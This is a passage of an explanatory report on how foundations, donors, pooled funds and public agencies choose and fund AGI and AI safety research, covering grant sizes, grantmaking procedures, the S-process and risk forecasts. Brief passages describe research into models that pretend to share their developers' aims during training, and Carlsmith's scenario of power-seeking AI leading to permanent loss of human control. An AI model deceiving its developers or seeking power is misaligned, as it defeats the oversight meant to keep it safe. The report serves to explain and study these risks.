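# How funders decide what to support in AGI research, and how their choices affect risk

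## Who pays for research on advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Technology companies pay for most of the research aimed at building it, using revenue and investors' money. Foundations, wealthy individuals and public agencies pay for a smaller share of that research, and for most of the work on its risks done outside the companies.

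Definitions of AGI vary. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of this area of philanthropy, describes it as AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a lower bar in 2018, defining AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Many funders avoid the term and speak of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A funder can prepare for such an effect without first deciding how wide a range of tasks the AI must be able to do.

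Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, for instance through better training methods. Safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing severe harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. One funder can pay for both. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the funding platform Manifund. Most of the foundation's AI portfolio goes to beneficial uses of AI and to faster progress in capabilities. Work on bias, discrimination and transparency is usually called AI ethics, which has its own researchers and donors.

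Funders in this field also often discuss counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same result, a grant to Alice may add little, because one of them would probably have found it anyway. Without the grant, the money might also have gone to someone else, or Alice might have spent the year on a more promising question. Funders can only guess at what would have happened without a grant, because nobody can observe it.

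*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. The seed money came from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The example is from Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker there (someone who finds, investigates and recommends grants, usually with other people's money). Both researchers had other offers, and Brewer thinks they would probably have gone elsewhere if the answer had been slower. She is describing her own employer's grant, but her reasoning is typical.

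### What each kind of funder can ask for

A foundation holds money that a donor, family or company has set aside, and gives it away for stated purposes. The largest foundation funding AI safety is Good Ventures, which belongs to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and relies on Coefficient to find and vet grants.

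A foundation can negotiate the terms of a grant before it pays. It can support an organisation without restriction, fund only part of its work, promise more money at agreed milestones, or offer to fund the same team for a different project. The Packard Foundation, a general-purpose American foundation, supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in "core support" for them in 2026, each for twelve months. Short terms matter because a grant normally gives the foundation no vote in how the recipient is run, so its main influence after paying is the decision whether to renew. Recipients know this, and 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers that applicants may treat a passing remark as a condition of funding.

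Individual donors who give directly can attach almost any lawful condition that a recipient will accept. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, provided that other funders matched it. Donors can also change their minds about money they have not yet paid. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises much of Tallinn's giving, withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Its funders declined to pay the remainder, though an earlier grant to the same person had already been paid.

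A donor adviser draws up a giving strategy for a rich client and recommends grants. Longview Philanthropy, which began in 2018, offers this service to people who give at least $1 million a year. Advisers can question applicants as closely as a foundation does, but the client makes the final decision. Coefficient works partly as an adviser, for example, and Good Ventures stopped funding some of the causes that Coefficient had chosen.

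In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and the fund's managers choose the grants. A donor who dislikes the results can stop giving but usually cannot veto a project. Some funds also restrict whose money they accept. Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit, pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. The charity that hosts a fund may also limit what it supports. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after nine years, its outgoing managers partly blamed friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy.

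Public agencies spend tax money, so they generally publish a call for proposals, set eligibility rules and require an account of the spending. AI Forge, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, takes proposals only from American universities, on set subjects, for awards of about $1.5 million over one year. Agencies can rarely fund an unknown person on intuition alone, but a private donor can do so quickly. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, makes speed part of the case for philanthropy, arguing in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that government will not move as fast on guardrails for AI and that companies should not be regulating themselves.

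Companies have the most control when they employ the researchers, since an employer can choose the question, the computing budget and what its staff may publish. They also give to outsiders, often in kind and often on narrow terms. Nvidia, the chipmaker, has committed computing time that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, has a $5 million safety fund open to small start-ups, except those that sell training data. Some corporate giving has little to do with safety research. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed $200 million alongside the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place fellows in non-profits.

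Unlike a donor, an investor in a company gets a claim on its profits, often a vote, and sometimes a seat on the board. The investor also has a financial reason to want the company to grow. Coefficient has tried to avoid this incentive. It invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it and Good Ventures donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits from companies its policy grants might affect.

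### How much they give

According to 80,000 Hours, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. The table compares that with recent giving. The 2024 and 2026 figures for Coefficient Giving come from its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the figures for other funders come from Manifund.

| Funder | Earlier year | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
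| All AI safety donors | about $9M (2017) | | |
| Coefficient Giving | $168M (2024) | $351M or $409M | over $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | | about $15M | $40M |
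| Schmidt Sciences | | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | | close to $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | | $1.2M | $4M |

Many of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates. Longview's $200 million figure comes from hiring materials it has since taken down. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of recipients by November. The rows also overlap. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants, has a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient,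 also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

The two figures for Coefficient's 2025 giving differ because they count different things. Coefficient's own total is $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building (training, fellowships, events and institutions that enable more people to work on a problem). Manifund reached $409 million by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund made 189 grants worth $324.3 million. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* describes that fund's remit as including governance and policy as well as technical research and training. The other $85 million came from 43 grants by a fund for work on global catastrophic risks, which covers more than AI.

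Coefficient's public lists omit some big grants, such as the $160 million it approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). In autumn 2026 the two lists together showed about $287 million for the year so far, while Coefficient reports committing $352 million to safety, security and field-building in August alone. The totals for past years change too. In mid-September 2026 the catastrophic-risk fund's 2025 total was $97 million, not $85 million. Manifund suspects that Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

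Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a third figure, narrower than the other two, of $157 million for technical AI safety research alone in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. Coefficient's own series of $168 million, $351 million and over $1 billion is the safest for judging growth because it keeps to one category, but even that series counts commitments rather than spending. The 2026 total, for example, includes a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, which Epoch will spend over three years.

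These sums are small compared with the industry's budgets. The 2026 column adds up to roughly $1.85 billion, some of it counted twice. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spend at least a hundred times as much, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, on data centres, chips and other equipment. The comparison is loose, since this capital spending also serves ordinary cloud customers and excludes researchers' salaries. Still, the gap affects what philanthropic money can buy. Coefficient reports that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company.

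### How the money grew

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 with gifts from a small group of private donors. The institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of AGI, but in 2005 it turned to AGI's dangers. Its lead donor, the technology investor Peter Thiel, met DeepMind's founders through Yudkowsky and became the company's first investor.

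Donors with larger technology fortunes began giving in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute and joined other donors in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Campos and Schiff count those pledges as money given. They date Open Philanthropy's AI programme to 2016, whereas Coefficient Giving dates its first support for the field to 2015. The dates probably differ because the first grants came before the programme was established. By 2023 the programme had given $330 million, including a 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI that people in the field still argue about.

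Much of the rest went into training people and starting organisations. Coefficient says it gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 fellows each.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the same month, ending the funding from a large new donor. Public attention drew funders towards policy. Open Philanthropy quickly expanded its grants for AI governance, and in April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models.

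The steepest growth came after 2024. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team concluded in early 2025 that better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable, and that the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. It issued a detailed call for proposals and made more than 200 grants that year. Coefficient gives two reasons for the further jump in 2026: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and new donors, many of them enriched by AI companies, may soon appear and need organisations able to use their money. It reports that staff time is now the main limit on its giving.

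## How a grant decision is made

Grantmakers in AI safety spend much of their time looking for people to fund, then decide which of them deserve a closer look. The fullest public account of this work is the 80,000 Hours guide that also supplied Catherine Brewer's example. Its author discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer. Several of the people interviewed work there, so the account probably fits Coefficient better than it fits other funders.

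### From first contact to renewal

One grant in the guide began with a grantmaker's suggestion rather than an application. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, had noticed that fellowships and similar programmes had a good record in AI safety. He suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, run a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

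Grantmakers find other recipients at conferences or through calls for proposals, which can bring in 500 projects at once. Some grantmakers read new research and ask the author what he or she would do with a million dollars.

The grantmaker then judges whether the project would matter if the team carried it out well, whether similar projects have worked, and whether the plan deals with the likely obstacles. In some other areas of philanthropy, a rough cost-effectiveness calculation would largely answer these questions. AI safety grantmakers rely more on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, according to 80,000 Hours. They still calculate parts of the answer, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress. If a fellowship costs $1 million and trains 20 people, a grantmaker can compare its cost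 of $50,000 per fellow with that of other fellowships. But nobody can calculate in the same way how much one trained fellow lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

A grantmaker's knowledge of the subject helps less in judging people. The grantmaker asks whether the applicants have the right experience and how much supervision they would need, since supervision takes time from other grants. Some jobs also call for a particular manner. According to the guide, grantmakers often voiced doubts that somebody would "come across well on Capitol Hill".

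Bad news about an applicant is harder to weigh. The guide describes a composite of several real cases, in which an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates. They have since had anger-management training and seem to get on with their present team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to mark the proposal down anyway and, if the grant goes ahead, how to find out whether the screaming has started again.

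Much of the evidence comes from the applicants, who have a reason to present it favourably. Grantmakers therefore talk to people who have worked closely with the applicants, and to neutral experts who can judge their work. If the experts disagree, the grantmaker needs enough background to decide whom to trust. Other funders' decisions are also evidence. A project that looks good may still need money because nobody noticed it, or because several funders considered it and declined for sound reasons. One grantmaker said he first looks for reasons to refuse, so that weak applicants hear quickly and he can spend more time on strong ones.

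Before paying a grant, the grantmaker settles any conditions and explains the case for it in writing to whoever approves it. The guide recommends stating which points the decision depends on and how strong the evidence is, so that a senior colleague can agree quickly or object for the right reasons. Outside donors often need a different document because they tend to know less about the field and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. That preference may count against useful but dull work.

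After payment, grantmakers and recipients may be in contact as rarely as once a year or as often as every other week. Some grantmakers do much more than check progress. Alex Lawsen, a senior program officer at Coefficient, has searched for board members on behalf of recipients, and another grantmaker found a performance coach for a first-time chief executive. This contact also informs the funder's renewal decision, but the recipient may not realise how that decision is going. Several grantmakers said they had warned a recipient about poor work, yet the recipient was shocked to lose the funding.

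### Staff investigation

Coefficient's own staff investigate most of its AI grants, roughly following the steps in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), published when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Promising applicants then sent research plans, a timetable, a budget and details of how they would organise the work. A short video call would probably complete the investigation of a small grant, while larger grants needed further discussion of the staff's main doubts. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months and paid only after legal checks. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million.

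The process has become quicker since then. Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff also do shorter investigations and skip some steps for proposals that are clearly good enough. They approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

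Coefficient removed approvals because the people closest to a grant know the most about it. But they are also the most likely to have become attached to it, and fewer colleagues now have to look for what they missed.

Staff can also act before anyone applies, as Hazell did. Coefficient began doing this on a larger scale in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, a search for people who might found AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, the funding starts at $200,000 for a new idea and can exceed $200 million for an established organisation that is ready to grow.

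### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the judgements of several part-time evaluators without requiring them to agree. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed this method, called the S-process, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation, because the evaluators and funders use software to see how different judgements would change the grants.

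The fund calls its evaluators recommenders. For each application, a recommender gives the software a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually falls because an organisation pays for its most useful work first. Each funder draws a similar curve for every recommender, showing how much the funder values letting that person direct another dollar.

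The software then divides the money by going through the recommenders in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). At each turn, it uses one recommender's curves to choose an application and allocates some money to it on that person's behalf.

Suppose a funder has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $200,000. A laboratory, a training course and a policy group have applied. The table shows how many points each recommender gives to each applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

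| Applicant | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 9, 4, 1 |
| Training course | 8, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Policy group | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 5, 1 |

If the software allocates $100,000 at a time and starts with Ana, it goes through four turns:

1. Ana's first $100,000 goes to the laboratory, which she rates at 10.
2. Ben also likes the laboratory best, but Ana has already paid for its first $100,000. A second would be worth only 4 to him, so his money goes to the policy group, at 6.
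3. Ana's remaining $100,000 goes to the course, at 8, because more money for the laboratory would be worth 6.
4. Ben's remaining $100,000 goes to the policy group again, at 5, because more for the laboratory would be worth 4.

The policy group ends with $200,000 and the other two with $100,000 each. If the funder had averaged the two sets of points and funded the projects with the highest averages, the laboratory would have received $200,000 and the policy group $100,000. Ana thinks the policy group is worthless, but the S-process lets Ben spend his share on it without her consent. The fund wants this result, and it says the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

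The funder's curves also affect the grants. If the funder trusted Ana with $300,000 and Ben with $100,000, Ana's extra money would go to the laboratory, and the policy group would lose half its grant.

The order of turns affects the result in this example because the steps are large, and smaller steps reduce this effect. If Ben had gone first, he would have funded the laboratory himself, and it would have ended with $200,000. Ben could also gain by understating how much he values the laboratory. If he went first but gave the laboratory's first $100,000 only 5 points, he would fund the policy group and leave the laboratory to Ana. The final allocation would then be worth 22 points by his true ratings, compared with 21 if he had reported them honestly. A funder who noticed could let him direct less money.

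In a real round the first calculation is a starting point for discussion. The recommenders vote on which topics to discuss, argue about them over several meetings and change their curves until the last meeting ends. Funders can adjust the final amounts and make grants that were not recommended.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes another part of the calculation, the synthetic mean recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the equally weighted average of all the recommenders' curves. It gives some money to applicants with broad support. FAR AI, a research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 recommendation this way in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing from the synthetic mean, but one group of three recommenders accounted for $1.56 million of its $1.61 million recommendation.

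A project with one strong supporter may also have strong opponents. The fund lets recommenders publicly disown a grant, and marks each objection with an asterisk. In 2025 a $667,000 recommendation to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, carried two asterisks, but the objectors could not block the grant.

The curves extend past the point where the budget runs out, so they can also guide other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for.

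#### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund. Tallinn is providing $34.10 million and Moskovitz the rest. Manifund describes it as the fund's first round with more than one funder, but the fund had named both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute as funders of its late-2023 round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned for a much smaller total. It divided the recommenders into a main track and two specialised tracks, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness. It gave the main track the largest expected budget because that track was to cover many values, including those two.

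| Source of recommendations | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom track | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness track | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic mean recommender | no separate estimate | $10.40M |
| Total | $14M–$28M | $63.13M |

Track totals are a more reliable guide to which evaluators directed the money than to what it funded, because recommenders evaluated applications well outside their own tracks. The freedom track's total is therefore not a measure of spending on freedom. In 2025 the same track recommended $13.99 million, also far above its estimate, but only $1.11 million of that year's money went to applications that targeted freedom alone.

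The process had problems before the results appeared. In September 2026 Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the fund, said the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also admitted that the company had not put forward some applications its evaluators recommended. The company says it does not want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

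It had also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The company now says that earlier messages wrongly suggested the panel could approve or veto a grant. The fund has named four of the nine, and three of those, FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation, were themselves recommended for funding in 2025.

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 recommenders called the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender thought the decisions were moderately good, and probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. This is one participant's guess, but that participant saw the applications.

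### Regranting and fast small grants

An annual funding round does not suit someone who must choose this month between a project and a job. One solution is regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to make grants using their own judgement.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers Speculation Grants, which individual grantmakers can approve before an application is evaluated in the main round. According to Manifund, about 40 people each control roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants. Approval also guarantees the applicant a place in the round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, so most applicants first had to persuade an individual grantmaker.

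The fund later deducts the early grant from the amount the round recommends. If the early grant was larger, the recipient keeps all of it. In 2025 the Secure AI Project received a Speculation Grant of $520,000, and the round then recommended $383,000. Across the whole round, these excesses totaled $590,000, less than 2% of the money.

Similarly, "direct grantors" on the Lightcone Commons platform can pay a project at once, and the next round pays them back out of the first money it allocates to that project. Direct grantors can therefore reuse their budget if the evaluators also like the projects they chose, but they may not get the money back if the evaluators don't.

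Manifund publishes its proposals, and its regrantors decide independently, sometimes within days. By November 2026, it had funded about 167 projects that year with a total of $7.05 million. Publishing proposals makes it easier for strangers to offer money or point out flaws, but a public proposal is a poor place for a confidential reference about the applicant.

BlueDot Impact makes much smaller grants. Applying for one of its Rapid Grants, worth up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. Applying for a career-change grant of up to $200,000 takes 45 minutes on average, and a decision takes 12 days. By November 2026, BlueDot had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, an average of about $7,200 each. Investigating a grant of that size for two months could cost more than the money lost when a grant occasionally fails.

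Small grants can still be hard to get. Grantmaking.ai, an initiative at Manifund, had $1 million for its first round and received 581 applications. It screened out 143, and its reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 of those, about one in three, received money.

### Expert review by public agencies

A public agency usually sends a research proposal to outside specialists, who assess it against published criteria. An official then reads their reviews and recommends whether to fund the proposal. The US National Science Foundation asks reviewers about a project's intellectual merit and its wider benefits to society. Applicants whom nobody at the agency has met can compete on their written proposals, and officials can cite the reviews to defend their decisions. But specialists who review one proposal at a time may not be asked whether a very different use of the money would reduce risk more.

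The National Science Foundation has recently given its own staff more discretion, according to Granted AI, a commercial site for grant applicants. The agency has cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two, one of which can come from inside the agency. The official in charge now decides whether to hold a panel discussion, which used to be standard for most competitions. Granted AI reports that the agency made these changes because of a backlog after it lost many of its programme officers in 2025. If this account is right, the agency has moved some way towards the staff investigations that private funders use.

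Private foundations that run open research competitions can be slow too. In May 2026, Schmidt Sciences closed calls for proposals on trustworthy AI and on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Decisions were due that summer, but by 1 November it had announced no winners.

A single fund can also combine public and private money. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million from backers that include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI.

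### Private information, technical advice and forecasts

All these procedures depend on what the people in them know, and some of that knowledge is private. A grantmaker may learn from former colleagues why a team broke up, or hear from two research groups that each is about to start the same project. Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that a board member might see inside one organisation, while a grantmaker might see inside ten. Such access helps a funder notice gaps, but outsiders cannot check a decision that rests on confidential conversations.

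Technical advisers influence which projects people propose. Open Philanthropy consulted its advisers before listing 21 research areas in its 2025 call. It starred its favourites, such as experiments on whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training. It used a dagger to mark areas where it would be harder to persuade, including wholly new approaches to controlling AI far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas the evaluators already knew.

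People who advise one funder may also run or have worked at another. Schmidt Sciences' advisory board for trustworthy AI includes JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy.

Funders choose research areas based on forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and how badly it might go. According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy began with a 2016 estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. It thought that good outcomes were the most likely, but that a 10% chance of so large a change justified preparing for bad ones.

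Open Philanthropy could not tell from that estimate what to fund. Stricter regulation in America and Europe might lower the risk, or it might move development to countries with weaker standards. Faster progress might make international politics less hostile, or it might leave too little time for safety work. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and supported people who disagreed with one another about the danger.

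Open Philanthropy also had its own researchers produce longer estimates. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) tried to predict when transformative AI would become affordable. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system by comparison with the human brain and evolution, then projected computing prices, algorithmic efficiency and how much developers would be willing to spend. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The biological comparisons are the weakest part of the method, because nobody knows whether a machine needs as much computation as a brain to learn the same things.

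Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level: 65%.
- People have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
- Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to use: 40%.
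- Some of these systems seek power and cause very great damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until people permanently lose control of almost everything: 40%.
- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure. If both 40% estimates were 60%, it would rise to about 12%. The calculation is still useful to a funder because it separates the points people disagree on, so someone can dispute the third step without rejecting the rest.

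Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do about a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. His model included AI's help with further AI research, and his median estimate was about three years. A short interval favours preparing safety research and institutions beforehand, since there would be little time to create them once the change was under way.

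Open Philanthropy also sought criticism of its views through an essay contest on AI risk, and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged them.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call described two dangers. AI systems of roughly human ability might develop goals that conflict with those of their users, and far more capable systems might defeat the methods that had worked until then. Staff chose research areas that addressed these dangers and planned to spend about $40 million over five months, or considerably more if the applications were good. The forecasts helped determine what research they looked for, but staff did not use a formula to turn them into a budget.

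Forecasts now affect how Coefficient Giving organises its staff. Claire Zabel, one of its senior grantmakers, started a team in 2025 to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Coefficient says its other teams specialise by subject and plan for a wider range of dates. This lets it act on forecasts that transformative AI will come soon without basing its whole programme on them.

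### The social-return bar

Coefficient also uses a minimum standard, or bar, to compare very different ways of helping people. It measures a grant's social return against the benefit of giving money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A return of 1,000 means each dollar does as much good as giving that person $1,000.

Coefficient Giving halved its bar for grants in July 2026. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the new figure as about 1,000, though 80,000 Hours still put it at 2,000 in August. In health terms, a grant must now save a year of healthy life for $100 or less, compared with $50 or less at the old bar.

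The bar depends partly on how much money Coefficient expects to have. A funder that starts with its best opportunities will reach weaker ones as it spends more, and the bar is the value of the last grant worth making. The bar was about 1,000 in 2022 and rose to roughly 2,100 in 2023, when Good Ventures' assets had fallen and staff had found better opportunities. Coefficient lowered it to 2,000 as the assets recovered. The July cut followed an increase in the money Coefficient expects from Good Ventures and other donors.

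The old and new figures both apply to global health and wellbeing. The July announcement sets no bar for AI grants, and Coefficient Giving gives no number when it describes faster approval for AI and biosecurity grants "clearly above our bar".

The same figure of $100 per healthy year of life would be hard to use for AI. Suppose a grant lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. If each person would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years, the grant saves 320,000 years, and at $100 a year it would be worth making if it cost up to $32 million. If the grant lowers the chance by only one in a billion, the limit falls to $32,000. A grantmaker who carefully checks the references and the budget may still have no way to tell which estimate is closer.

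## The case for funding the developers of AGI

A funder who worries about AGI may still have reasons to support its developers. AGI could do enough good to deserve charitable or public money. A cautious donor might also gain some influence over how a developer behaves.

### AGI as a charitable cause

The founders of the Singularity Institute wanted to build AGI because they expected it to do enormous good. An AI that outperformed people at every cognitive task could presumably do medical research. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AGI eventually prevented one death in ten, bringing it forward by a year would save six million lives. A donation that brought it forward by just an hour would save almost 700, which few charities could match.

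Similar arithmetic shows why somebody with these hopes might stop hurrying, as the institute did around 2005. Campos and Schiff recount that its staff had come to believe that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could cause severe harm and perhaps human extinction. With eight billion people alive, an extra 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million deaths on average, more than the six million that AGI would prevent by arriving a year early. On these numbers, bringing AGI forward by a year is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.075 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The limit rises to 0.75 points if AGI would prevent every death, and is much lower if the lives of future generations also count.

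AGI could bring large benefits and still not need charitable funding. Companies expect to profit from it and already spend heavily on the equipment, so a donation towards the same research would add very little. The case for charity is stronger where companies neglect a promising approach. Astera, a non-profit institute that the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb founded with his wife, Seemay Chou, argues that in science generally, risky, slow or unpopular work often misses out on both public funding and private investment.

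In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) applies the argument to AGI. Astera has committed more than $1 billion over the next decade to building AGI on principles taken from the brain. Most developers are scaling up transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and McCaleb fears that the field could get stuck improving one design. He points out that people can learn a task from a few examples, while current systems need enormous datasets and still struggle to plan far ahead.

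The AGI researchers will work alongside a neuroscience division, to which Astera (2025) committed at least another $600 million. According to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, the neuroscientists plan to record the brain activity of mice navigating mazes. The AI researchers will then try to turn the findings into new designs. Dileep George, who left Google DeepMind to lead the AGI work, told Forbes that philanthropy suits this stage because start-ups have to worry about the next funding round and the demonstration needed to win it.

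Investors have been more patient than this argument implies. Forbes compared Astera with two other AI ventures that have billions of dollars and no clear plan for a commercial product. It also reported that AMI, AI scientist Yann LeCun's laboratory, had raised $1 billion in its first funding round to work on models of the physical world. Private investors will evidently fund some alternatives to the usual approach, at least when a well-known person is raising the money. Brain-inspired AGI may still be neglected, but Astera would have to show that investors had turned down this particular research.

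McCaleb also thinks that an AI built more like a brain would be easier to understand, and so safer. This is a guess, because neuroscientists can't yet explain how the brain produces most thought, which is partly why Astera is paying them to find out. Resembling a brain also wouldn't guarantee that an AI is safe, since people deceive one another and seize power.

Astera's plan to publish its research openly makes the safety question more pressing. If the new designs worked, companies with far more computing power could copy them, including some that took less care. Open publication makes sense for a donor who mainly wants the benefits of AGI to spread, but one who mainly fears AGI would be funding an advance while giving up control over who used it.

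Astera has also supported for-profit AI research. It led a $200 million funding round for the AI laboratory Imbue, according to Threshold's *AI research lab Imbue nabs $200 million to build AI ‘agents’*. The round valued Imbue at more than $1 billion.

Governments have a further reason to fund research, because a country can benefit from it even when no investor could profit. The US National Science Foundation, in partnership with Astera, is spending $380 million across 20 recipients on a network of automated laboratories. The programme is meant to advance both AI and laboratory equipment, but is not an attempt to build AGI.

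Some state support aims at AGI. Beijing's city government backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. A government that fears losing a race may fund AGI even if it would prefer that everyone slow down. But its spending gives the other side a reason to hurry, so the public benefit of winning has to be weighed against the danger of a faster race.

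### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

A donor who expects companies to build AGI anyway may care more about who takes part in their decisions than about the benefits of speed. If a few organisations will decide how carefully to proceed, modest influence inside one of them could matter more than a large research programme outside. Open Philanthropy acted on this reasoning in March 2017, when it recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years.

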